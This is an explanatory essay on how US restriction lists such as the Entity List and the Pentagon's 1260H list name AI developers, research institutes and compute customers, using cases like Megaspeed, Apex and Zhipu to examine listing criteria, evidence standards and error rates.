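# Designing restriction lists that name AI developers, research institutes and compute customers

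## What a restriction list is and what it does to those it names

A restriction list is a government's published list of organisations with which certain dealings are banned or require permission. Governments keep such lists for exports, public contracts, investment and research funding. The best documented is the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has published since 1997. It names foreign businesses, research institutions, public bodies and individuals. In recent years these have included AI developers, AI research institutes and companies that buy AI chips or rent out computing power.

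On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that had been a major buyer of Nvidia's AI chips, and six firms connected with it. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that the stated reason for the listing was a significant risk of such diversion. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that suppliers now need a US government licence to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export controls, and that the Commerce Department will probably refuse it. Megaspeed says it obeys the controls. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions is one of the seven firms, says Apex was listed in error and has never diverted restricted chips.

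The next day, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that the country's investment authority would advise all data centre operators not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. US law did not require this, because the Entity List covers shipments of goods, software and technology, not floor space or electricity. But Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips in another company's data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, so the advice threatened the use of chips already in place. Customers also had money at stake. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia, according to an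 unnamed person cited by CNA.

### Licences and the presumption of denial

A listing restricts exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, but only of items under the Export Administration Regulations, the US export rules. Those items include American products and some foreign products that depend on American technology. A supplier whose goods fall outside the rules can sell to a listed firm without asking the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirm that a US company can still deal with a listed organisation, but call any such transaction a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks. A US company can buy from a listed firm, since BIS has no authority over imports, and a bank can send the firm money as long as the payment has no link to an unlawful export.

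To supply a listed firm with anything the export rules cover, a seller needs a licence, which is official permission for a particular sale or set of sales. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* page, even a low-sensitivity product that could otherwise go to the same country without a licence needs one if the buyer's entry covers "all items". The standard exceptions to licensing almost never apply. A sale also needs a licence if a listed firm has any role in it, from purchaser to end user, including as a buying agent or freight forwarder for someone else. Sellers who break these rules risk civil and criminal penalties.

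BIS then judges the application under a policy stated in the buyer's entry. The most common policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way. If two policies apply to one sale and either requires denial, BIS refuses. The seller has to apply, and a seller with other customers has little reason to spend time on an application it expects to lose. A presumption of denial therefore probably stops many sales that sellers never ask BIS to approve.

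The listing mainly made it harder for Megaspeed to get licences. Megaspeed already needed them for the chips it wanted most, because four days earlier the United States had begun to require licences for high-end AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies and their subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, points out that the country-wide rule imposed only a licence requirement, while the listing added a presumption of denial. The listing also covered less advanced equipment and software that a data centre needs to keep running.

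### One list, many sets of terms

Each entry on the Entity List has its own licence requirement and review policy, and these can differ within one batch of names. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added 37 organisations that March. Four groups from that rule show how the terms vary.

| Organisations named | Reason BIS gave | Review of licence applications |
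|---|---|---|
| 4Paradigm (an AI developer), Inspur (cloud computing) and four others | Acquiring US items for China's military modernisation | Presumption of denial, with certain foreign-made items also needing a licence |
| BGI Research and two other genetics organisations | Risk of aiding state surveillance and of diversion to China's military | Case by case for infectious-disease items and some protective equipment; presumption of denial for the rest |
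| A Burmese ministry and two communications firms | Surveillance equipment and services for the military regime | Case by case for telecoms infrastructure and consumer devices; presumption of denial for the rest |
| Three electronics firms in Belarus, Russia and Taiwan | Contributing to Russia's military industry | Denial for everything except ordinary food and medicine |

The exceptions depend on why an entity was listed. BIS wanted to keep surveillance equipment from Burma's rulers without cutting the population off from telephones, and it left open the possibility of exporting disease-control supplies to a genetics institute that it distrusted for other reasons.

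For AI companies, the clause about foreign-made items matters more than any of these. Marked in the Entity List as "footnote 4", it extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Megaspeed's entry lacks the footnote. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the listing would have essentially no effect on the company's ability to buy Nvidia's processors. Tom's Hardware disagreed, because a separate US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware seems right about the most powerful chips, but the missing footnote may leave a gap for weaker ones, which fall below that rule's thresholds.

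### Contracts and private refusals

The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence act, affects purchases from the companies it names rather than sales to them. It identifies what the department calls Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The original act attached no immediate penalty to the label, but Congress has since added several. According to the *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries* page of the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself), the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control from 30 June 2026, and the ban widens to goods and services that incorporate those of listed companies from 30 June 2027.

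The 2027 ban's reach into supply chains is unsettled. The statute, which Wifcon reproduces in *Sec. 805. Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement*, exempts "components", a defined term in procurement law. A law firm's briefing, Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, nonetheless treats components as the minimum the coming regulations might cover. A contractor that needs more time can ask for a waiver, but must give a compelling justification and a plan for phasing out the listed supplier.

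The 1260H list affects AI developers directly because, since 17 January 2026, Pentagon contractors have needed a waiver to use listed companies' AI products in their contract work. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to the list, both of which build large AI models. A contractor using one of Alibaba's models on a Pentagon project then had to stop or request a waiver.

The Entity List limits what a company can obtain, while the 1260H list limits whom it can sell to. Being on one list does not automatically impose the other's limits. Eric Lowe, in *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, gives the example of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory chip maker that has been on the Entity List since 2022. Apple has looked into buying its chips, which the export listing does not prevent. Similarly, a 1260H listing does not by itself create a licence requirement for exports,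 although Mondaq warns exporters that it raises the risk of breaching separate rules on sales to military users.

A seller can also keep its own no-sell list of customers it will not serve. The list has no statutory backing, so it binds only the company that wrote it. A refused customer can try a competitor but usually cannot appeal to a public agency. The seller can act the same day on suspicion alone, and can withhold things that an export rule may not cover, such as an account for using an AI model over the internet. Public lists also influence private ones, since BIS advises exporters to screen every transaction against the Entity List and to treat any match as a warning. A cautious compliance department may well find it simpler to refuse a listed firm everything, including what the law allows.

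### What developers, institutes and compute customers stand to lose

To train and sell models, AI developers need chips or cloud services that run on them, and they often want access to other companies' models. The Entity List applies most directly to chips. A developer that rents computing power from a data centre abroad may not receive any goods, which is one reason the November 2026 rule on chip shipments also restricts remote access to advanced computing by certain customers in China and elsewhere.

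How much a listing hurts a developer varies widely. When 4Paradigm applied to sell shares in Hong Kong a month after its 2023 listing, it stated that the sanctions should have no material effect and that no material investor, customer or supplier had left, the South China Morning Post reported. A company seeking investors has a strong incentive to say that, though a false statement in a share filing would also be risky. Huawei, the telecoms company that BIS listed in 2019 and then put under special restrictions, was hurt much more. Its revenue fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2021, according to the economist Stephen Roach in *Sanctions as a Source of Conflict*, before it rebuilt its business around Chinese suppliers. The difference is probably that Huawei sold phones that depended on advanced chips from Taiwan, while 4Paradigm sold mainly software. A listing can also damage a company's reputation.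 After BIS listed Megvii, a facial-recognition developer, in 2019, Goldman Sachs said that it was "evaluating" its part in the company's planned share offering, Fortune (2019) reported.

Research institutes need equipment and collaborators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, saying it had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy, a private non-profit body, said it was shocked and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Export law still allows a listed institute to do a good deal of joint work. BIS does not require a licence for the results of fundamental research, provided that nobody restricts their publication, and it counts a listed university's employees, but not its students, as part of the university.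 Funders may exert more pressure. Since March 2026, Lowe notes, recipients of Pentagon research money have had to certify that they will not use it for work with any organisation on a set of lists that includes the Entity List and the 1260H list. The rule covers funding for basic, open research, which the Pentagon had previously regulated lightly.

Compute customers are organisations that buy AI chips or rent computing power, for their own use or to rent out again. A cloud company such as Megaspeed is the most exposed of all, because it sells access to US-controlled hardware. It needs new chips to grow and replacement parts to maintain its existing capacity, and its tenants and lenders depend on the same supply.

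### Why governments name names

A government that fears its chips will reach a foreign army can block sales to the whole country or only to named buyers. The United States mostly chose naming with China. Lowe, of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a US policy institute, explains that China's economy was so large and so entangled with others that a broad blockade would have caused severe harm, including to the United States. Naming was the "regulatory scalpel", which lets other trade continue if officials can identify a threat precisely. When names are published, companies also know in advance whom to avoid and do much of the checking themselves. Cases are easier to prosecute too, since a seller can hardly claim not to have known about a name in the official register.

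The argument depends on officials being able to identify the organisations that pose the harm, and on the harm staying with those organisations. AI chips meet that condition poorly. A buyer can resell them or rent them out remotely, and it is cheap to found a new company to do so. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly asked whether Nvidia had been selling to "pass-through shell companies". That month's country-wide chip rule is a class rule, which applies to every organisation with a stated feature, in this case its location. The rule suggests that Washington no longer trusts lists of names alone to control the most advanced hardware.

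Some people accept the case for precision but think governments have undermined it by overusing lists. Lowe himself compares the many poorly coordinated US lists to death by a thousand cuts. Roach objects that blaming particular companies turns a policy dispute into a personal one and invites retaliation in kind. China has its own Unreliable Entity List, which it first used in February 2023 against the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Both objections have force, but they apply more to long, loosely drawn lists than to naming itself. The obvious alternative, a ban on a whole country, would reduce sellers' trade more and would hardly offend that country's government less.

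### From missile programmes to AI

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to tell exporters which foreign organisations might divert their goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The grounds for listing later widened to almost anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy, a change that Roach dates from 2008. The Belfer Center's *United States Entity List*, an analysis of additions up to 2020, found that the emphasis shifted from aerospace and missile firms to makers of surveillance equipment and chips, and from the Middle East to Russia and then China.

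The United States first added a sizeable group of AI developers to the Entity List in October 2019, on human rights grounds. The Federal Register's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu, for their part in the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. The stated reason for listing 4Paradigm in 2023 and the Beijing academy in 2025 was military. The stated reason for listing Megaspeed in 2026 was the risk that chips would end up with someone else.

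This widening makes it harder to tell a good list from a bad one, because both of the usual faults depend on what the list is for. An over-broad list names organisations that do not pose the harm it exists to prevent. This can easily happen. Several bodies of India's Department of Atomic Energy are on the Entity List, and some of them run hospitals. Because a listing normally covers an organisation's branches, BIS had to state that the hospitals are not covered and were never meant to be. An under-inclusive list leaves out organisations that do pose the harm. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, the Entity List was under-inclusive until 23 November 2026, while the company remained free to buy chips as an official Nvidia partner.

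Apex is the harder case. It does not belong on the list if the list is meant to name firms that have diverted chips and Alibaba is telling the truth. But BIS cited a risk of diversion, and Apex could pose that risk even if it has never diverted chips.

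## How listing criteria are written and how much evidence they demand

Whether Apex belongs on the Entity List depends on the listing criterion, the test an organisation must meet before a government may name it. Of the two main US lists, the Entity List has a test that concerns what an organisation has done or might do, while the 1260H test mostly concerns whom it has ties to. Both require far less proof than a criminal conviction.

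### How a name gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments, decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have a vote. The Treasury gives advice when needed but does not vote, according to BIS's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)* page. The committee's procedure, which BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out, runs as follows:

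1. Any member department proposes a name to the chair, a Commerce official, who circulates the proposal to the others.
2. The departments review it and vote within 30 days, unless they all agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a name.
3. A department that dislikes the result can take the matter to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President. A vote without a majority also moves up a level.
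4. The committee states which section of the export rules justifies the listing and, where that section leaves them open, sets the licence requirement and review policy.
5. BIS drafts the entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices.

The organisation being listed takes no part in the process. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change the list without inviting comments first. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which named the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and 11 companies, took effect on 25 March, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Sellers had until 24 April to complete shipments already on their way.

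BIS can also bypass the public list by telling a particular exporter, on the same evidence, that sales to a certain customer need a licence. This is quicker and more discreet, but it binds only the exporters BIS has informed.

### Why names accumulate

Three of the four departments must vote to add a name to the list, but all four must agree to remove one or change the terms of its entry. A single department can therefore keep an organisation on the list when the other three think it no longer belongs there.

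Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four departments has an 80 per cent chance of supporting any proposal, independently of the others. At least three, enough to add a name, would agree about 82 per cent of the time. All four, the number needed to remove one, would agree only about 41 per cent of the time. Proposals to add names would therefore succeed about twice as often as proposals to remove them.

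Departments that want a removal can appeal an objection to senior bodies, whose decisions do not have to be unanimous. But someone has to care enough about a foreign company to take its case to senior officials, and whoever supports a removal may get the blame if the company later misbehaves. Entries also have no expiry date. In *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008), the rule that created this procedure, BIS promised a systematic review of the whole list at least once a year. The current procedure requires only "regular" reviews.

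BIS reverses the voting rule for its approved list of "validated end-users", foreign customers that may receive certain goods without individual licences. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to admit a customer but only a majority to remove one. The restrictive outcome is therefore easier to reach on both lists. This is reasonable if wrongly allowing a sale does more harm than wrongly blocking one, which may be true of advanced chips because the seller cannot get them back. It is harder to defend when an entry is merely out of date.

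### What the Entity List standard requires

BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* allows the committee to list a foreign organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials must be able to point to particular facts, so a general distrust of Chinese companies would not be enough. But the facts only have to make the belief reasonable. US courts use similar words for the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street.

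The activity does not have to be illegal or involve American goods. When BIS proposed the standard, one commenter asked it to avoid listing companies that obey the laws of their own countries, especially in allied states. BIS refused because the standard was meant to protect American interests, which other countries' laws may not protect.

The regulation gives five examples of activities that can justify a listing:

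- supporting people engaged in acts of terror
- strengthening the armed forces of a government that the United States has designated a sponsor of terrorism, or its ability to support terrorism
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons against US interests, or supplying parts, technology or money for this
- preventing US officials from checking how a buyer uses controlled goods
- behaving in a way that risks breaking the export rules, where advance review of sales would help BIS to prevent violations

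None of the five examples mentions AI, supercomputers or surveillance. The second does not cover help for China's armed forces because, as BIS noted in 2008, the United States had never designated China a sponsor of terrorism. When BIS listed the Beijing academy for military AI work, it cited the section as a whole rather than any one example. It could do so because the examples are only illustrations, and any activity contrary to US interests is sufficient grounds for listing.

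The example about inspections is broader now than in 2008, when BIS insisted that the organisation itself must have caused the check to fail. The current text also covers a foreign government that persistently fails to cooperate, and states that an organisation may pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control. A data centre operator could therefore be listed because its government will not let American inspectors in.

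### The definition of a Chinese military company

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, rather than a committee, decides whether a company belongs on the 1260H list by applying a definition that Congress wrote. The company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and it must operate directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also meet one of two further tests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) reproduces these tests as they stood before Congress amended them in December 2024.

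The first test originally covered companies owned by, controlled by or acting on behalf of the People's Liberation Army or another body under China's Central Military Commission. The second covered any "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is a Chinese government strategy that, according to the Pentagon, gives the army access to technology from seemingly civilian companies, universities and research programmes (Baker McKenzie, *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, 2026).

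A company counted as a military-civil fusion contributor if it met any one of eight conditions. Four are good evidence of military work: holding a Chinese military production licence, advertising on a military procurement platform, having official "defense enterprise" status, and taking direction from the state agency for defence science and industry. Three are much weaker evidence: having a research partnership with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, being located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, and knowingly receiving state help through science programmes that began under military industrial planning. The eighth condition covered any other organisation that the Secretary of Defense considered appropriate.

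The June 2026 list shows how far the amended definition reaches. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), Alibaba meets the first test because it is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and the second because it is affiliated with the industry ministry. The Pentagon gave the same two reasons for Baidu and did not describe the affiliation in either case. CloudWalk, a facial-recognition developer, qualified through indirect state ownership and a "Little Giant" award, which Beijing gives to small companies in key industries.

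Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, complained to The Wire China that the Pentagon had not explained what "affiliated" or "indirectly affiliated" means. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* points out that the Pentagon does not have to publish its evidence either.

### Four kinds of criterion

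Listing criteria can be based on past conduct, ownership or affiliation, capability, or future risk. Many entries combine these, but each requires different evidence and leads to different errors.

Past conduct is the easiest ground to defend because officials can prove it with shipping records, contracts, payments or a failed inspection. In March 2025 BIS listed six subsidiaries of the cloud company Inspur for buying or trying to buy American items for government or military supercomputer projects. A conduct test may wrongly catch a reseller whose customer lied to it, or a company that has changed hands since the offence. It misses organisations that have hidden their conduct well and those that have not acted yet, such as a smuggler's newly founded company. But it gives a listed organisation a reason to behave better, because BIS may remove one that has stopped the activity and is unlikely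 to resume it, although officials have to predict whether it will resume.

Ownership is often easier to prove than affiliation, since share registers and annual reports may be enough. In June 2026, the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, to its annual list of companies it accuses of aiding the Chinese military. WuXi called this a mistake and denied any affiliation with a Chinese military or government body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. Six months earlier, the House Select Committee on China (2025) had told the Pentagon that representatives of two military medical institutions had sat on WuXi's management committee and that a military-civil fusion fund had invested in the company. The two sides may disagree less about the facts than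 about whether such links amount to affiliation.

A broad affiliation test catches companies whose links to the state are routine. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, argued in court that the Pentagon's reading of the law would let it label almost any commercial company in China "military", including hundreds of American and international ones. The court sided with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the concern is fair because the industry ministry oversees much of Chinese manufacturing and technology. The same test can miss a private company that has no state shareholders and quietly sells to the army.

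A company can escape an ownership test by changing its shareholders, and it can turn down a state award, but it can hardly cut its ties with the ministry that regulates it. Leaving the American market may be easier. In June 2026 the Pentagon dropped ten companies or subsidiaries for a reason unrelated to whether they had military ties. It had decided that they did not operate in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

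Under a capability test, a government lists an organisation for what it can build or operate. Neither US list has a pure test of this kind, but BIS came close in March 2025, when it listed four companies for their part in developing Chinese exascale supercomputers, machines that perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. BIS also said the four had done manufacturing for Sugon, a server maker already on the list for supplying military users. Evidence of capability is often public, because AI developers publish technical papers and benchmark scores. However, a strong model or a large computer can serve entirely civilian purposes, and a small team can adapt a freely available model for an army without showing any unusual capability. An organisation would have to become worse at its work or stop publishing its results to escape the test, and secrecy would leave foreign governments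 knowing less. A fixed threshold also catches more organisations every year as computing gets cheaper.

Future risk is the hardest ground to prove or disprove. BIS cited it for Megaspeed, and in 2018 for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker that it said posed a significant risk of becoming involved in harmful activities. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025), a law review comment, suggests that officials were probably more worried about the survival of American chip makers than about that risk. Officials have to infer risk from a company's owners, customers, location and secrecy. They may list an organisation that would never have done anything wrong, and they will rarely find out, because the listing reduces its opportunity to do wrong. They will also miss front companies whose paperwork looks ordinary. A listed company can invite inspections and vet its customers more carefully,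 but it cannot remove a risk that comes from its government or its location.

A government that waits for proof of diversion will often act after the chips have gone. It could compromise by matching the penalty to the evidence. The fifth example in the Entity List rules allows a listing for conduct that risks a violation, because reviewing sales in advance can help prevent one. Case-by-case review would often be enough for that purpose. A presumption of denial is much harsher, and it seems easier to justify when officials can show what the organisation has already done.

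### What error rates do to a list

How strict should the evidence be? An illustrative example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that officials are considering 1,000 organisations, of which 50 are real targets and 950 are not. They can choose between two tests:

| | Looser test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets named | 40 of 50 (80 per cent) | 30 of 50 (60 per cent) |
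| Others wrongly named | about 48 of 950 (5 per cent) | about 10 of 950 (1 per cent) |
| Total names on the list | about 88 | about 40 |
| Share of names that are correct | a little under half | about three-quarters |
| Real targets missed | 10 | 20 |

Most of the names the looser test produces are mistakes, even though it wrongly names only one innocent organisation in 20, because innocent organisations outnumber targets 19 to 1. The share of mistakes rises as targets get rarer. With only 10 real targets among the 1,000, the same test would name 8 of them and about 50 innocent organisations.

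The stricter test wrongly names about 38 fewer organisations than the looser one but misses 10 more targets. The looser test is therefore better only if missing one target does more harm than wrongly naming about four organisations. That may well be true for a company that supplies chips to a weapons laboratory, but it is less likely for a company when the only evidence against it is an award from a ministry.

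Errors also depend on how a law combines its tests. A company counts as a military-civil fusion contributor if it meets any one of the conditions. If eight such conditions each wrongly caught 1 per cent of the 950 innocent organisations, independently of one another, together they would catch nearly 8 per cent, or about 73. Requiring two kinds of evidence catches fewer innocent organisations but misses more real targets. If the two tests in the table were independent and officials named only organisations that met both, they would name about 24 real targets, miss 26, and name on average less than one innocent organisation.

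Outsiders cannot calculate these error rates for the real lists, because they see little of the evidence and nobody knows how many true targets exist. Some indirect evidence suggests the errors are not small. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping US Lists Seek to Restrict Trade Investment That Support Chinese Military* (2021) compared US lists that use similar criteria to identify companies tied to China's military. Only 20 of the 86 organisations named on at least one list appeared on all of them. The lists' different legal bases and purposes may explain part of the mismatch, but the Wisconsin Project also took it as a sign that such ties are hard to establish.

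### The objection that "national security" has no limit

Better evidence does not help much if the criterion it must meet is unclear. The main legal criticism of the Entity List is that "national security" has no obvious boundary. The 2018 export control act names specific threats, including weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, dangerous foreign military programmes and the disruption of critical infrastructure. But, as Moloney explains, it also lists much wider aims, such as keeping American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. Almost any successful foreign technology company could threaten that leadership. Critics say that such a loose term lets officials pursue political or economic interests in the name of national security, and China's commerce ministry has made the same accusation.

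Companies and other commenters raised similar objections before the current standard took effect. One called the proposal seriously flawed and imprecise. Another wanted BIS to act on possible export violations only when there was a substantial risk of an imminent and serious violation. BIS replied that the seriousness of a violation depends on the facts of each case, and that a licence requirement can prevent violations that are not yet imminent. It also argued that nobody could describe in advance every act that might harm American interests. Under the older, narrower rules, BIS sometimes had no basis for listing a company it was worried about and resorted to one-off orders.

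Later events support BIS's case for flexibility, since a list of forbidden acts written in 2008 would probably not have mentioned renting out AI chips. Moloney also accepts that BIS needs room to respond to unexpected threats. He expects courts to keep upholding its broad reading, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies merely because a law is ambiguous. Moloney proposes that the committee give listed parties factual reasons and cite the part of the act that applies.

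BIS has a weaker case for saying so little about its reasons, although it must protect intelligence sources, and a company that knew a listing was coming could stock up on chips. BIS also has reason to want to choose its evidence freely. One commenter, who had worked on licence reviews in government, said much of the intelligence was poor or outdated and wanted the committee to use only reports less than two years old that the Director of National Intelligence had certified. BIS refused because a fixed rule could exclude reliable information.

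BIS could still give fuller reasons once it has listed someone. In 2008 a commenter suggested that BIS publish the reason for each entry, citing a Japanese government warning list as a model. BIS declined because it saw the list as a notice of licence requirements. It does give reasons in its Federal Register notices, but they are often brief. For the Beijing academy, BIS did not identify a project, a military customer or a date. Officials could often disclose the type of activity and roughly when it happened without exposing a source. If they do not, a listed organisation may not know what it must stop doing, and exporters cannot tell which of their other customers pose the same risk.

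## Which AI developers to name

BIS put the Beijing company Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 with a one-sentence explanation. Zhipu builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and was the first Chinese developer of such models to be listed, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. Nearly two years later, its case is the best available evidence of what naming a developer achieves.

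### The Zhipu listing

BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered Zhipu and nine related companies. BIS wrote that they advance China's "military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but did not name a product, a military customer or a date. BIS was more specific about the only other company the notice added, which it accused of helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, for advanced Chinese factories. Suppliers need a licence to send any of the 11 companies anything the US export rules cover, and licence applications face a presumption of denial.

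Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In a statement that Geopolitechs translated, it lists the models it has developed since 2020 and argues that a company with its own core technology will suffer no material effect. This does not answer the charge, since a company can own all its technology and still work for an army. Zhipu's published entry does not carry footnote 4, which extends a listing to certain foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs reported that it does, so some readers believed the listing was broader than it is.

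More specific evidence of military ties came out only later. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models, with an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. According to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, the investigation found that people connected with a Chinese military hacking unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that four Zhipu founders worked on a research project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence, according to a summary by Seyfferth (2026) for the German website Dr. Web.

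The visits suggest that military hackers took an interest in Zhipu, but they do not show what Zhipu did for them. Shared funding for a research project is even weaker evidence. Still, either allegation would have given Zhipu a specific claim to answer, which BIS's sentence did not.

The listing did not cut Zhipu off from funding. Tencent and Alibaba were already backing the company, and investors had valued it at close to US$3 billion in 2024, TechCentral reported. OpenAI, an American competitor, later put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than US$1.4 billion, according to CryptoRank. In December 2025 Zhipu issued a prospectus to list its shares in Hong Kong.

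Zhipu's source of computing power is less clear. In January 2026 the company announced an image model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Invezz (2026) reported that it had sped up its work with Chinese chipmakers since the listing. Its prospectus stated that it had bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023. But on 4 December 2026 CNN published research by Tesari, a private intelligence firm, suggesting that Zhipu relies heavily on Nvidia chips to train its models, probably through the Chinese cloud company Capital Online. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱被指靠英伟达晶片训练模型 美议员拟收紧出口管制*, CNN checked the findings against Chinese company records and press reports but did not establish which chips Zhipu used or whether anyone had broken the law. Capital Online runs more than 20,000 AI processors, 90 per cent of them from Nvidia, according to a company filing cited in Mint's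 *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases*.

Both accounts could be true, because the prospectus refers to buying chips and Tesari's research suggests renting them. Some of the chips may also predate the controls, since Nvidia could lawfully sell its A800 chip to commercial customers in China at times during 2022 and 2023. The Entity List restricts new supplies to a listed firm but does not clearly stop that firm from renting time on chips another Chinese company already owns, although Tesari's intelligence chief told CNN that he could see no legal way for a company like Zhipu to use the technology in question.

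Zhipu's models have kept improving. Its GLM 5.2 was the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, until Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that GLM 5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index of AI benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored 57, and the top closed American model scored three points higher. By the time of the House report, the US standards institute NIST had identified a newer Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

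The listing may have slowed Zhipu down; nobody knows how good these models would have been without it. But it did not stop the company from reaching the level of capability that most worries US officials.

### What a listing adds to the ban on advanced chips

Every company headquartered in China already needs a US licence for advanced AI chips, so the most obvious effect of a listing applies even to Chinese companies BIS hasn't named. What a listing adds depends on the product and on how strictly BIS applies the general rule.

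For advanced chips, a listing matters most when the government relaxes its general controls on sales to China. In January 2026 the Trump administration did so for two fairly powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to Chinese commercial buyers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that a listing would override the relaxed policy for the firm it names, so Zhipu, which is listed, was at a disadvantage to its unlisted Chinese rivals. That disadvantage may not last. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence, and Congress is close to passing tighter controls on all Chinese buyers, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

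Listing a developer by name does very little to prevent smuggling, because a smuggler who ignores a class rule has little reason to respect a list of names. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published parameters of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Six models released since April 2026 contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The patterns come from the hardware that generated the models' starting values, so they suggest but do not prove that Blackwell chips also did the training. If they did, all four companies got round a class rule that already covered them.

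Listing a developer changes its legal access to ordinary hardware the most. An unlisted Chinese developer can buy many standard processors, servers and network switches from American suppliers without a licence, while a listed one needs a licence for each and will probably not get it. It can still buy Chinese equipment, or foreign equipment outside the export rules. Listing therefore probably raises the developer's expenses and delays its work, but does not stop it from training models.

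An American company needs a licence to send a listed developer commercial software or controlled technical information. But the export rules generally do not cover software published for anyone to download, including much of the basic software for training AI. American developers can also refuse access to their own models without BIS acting. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

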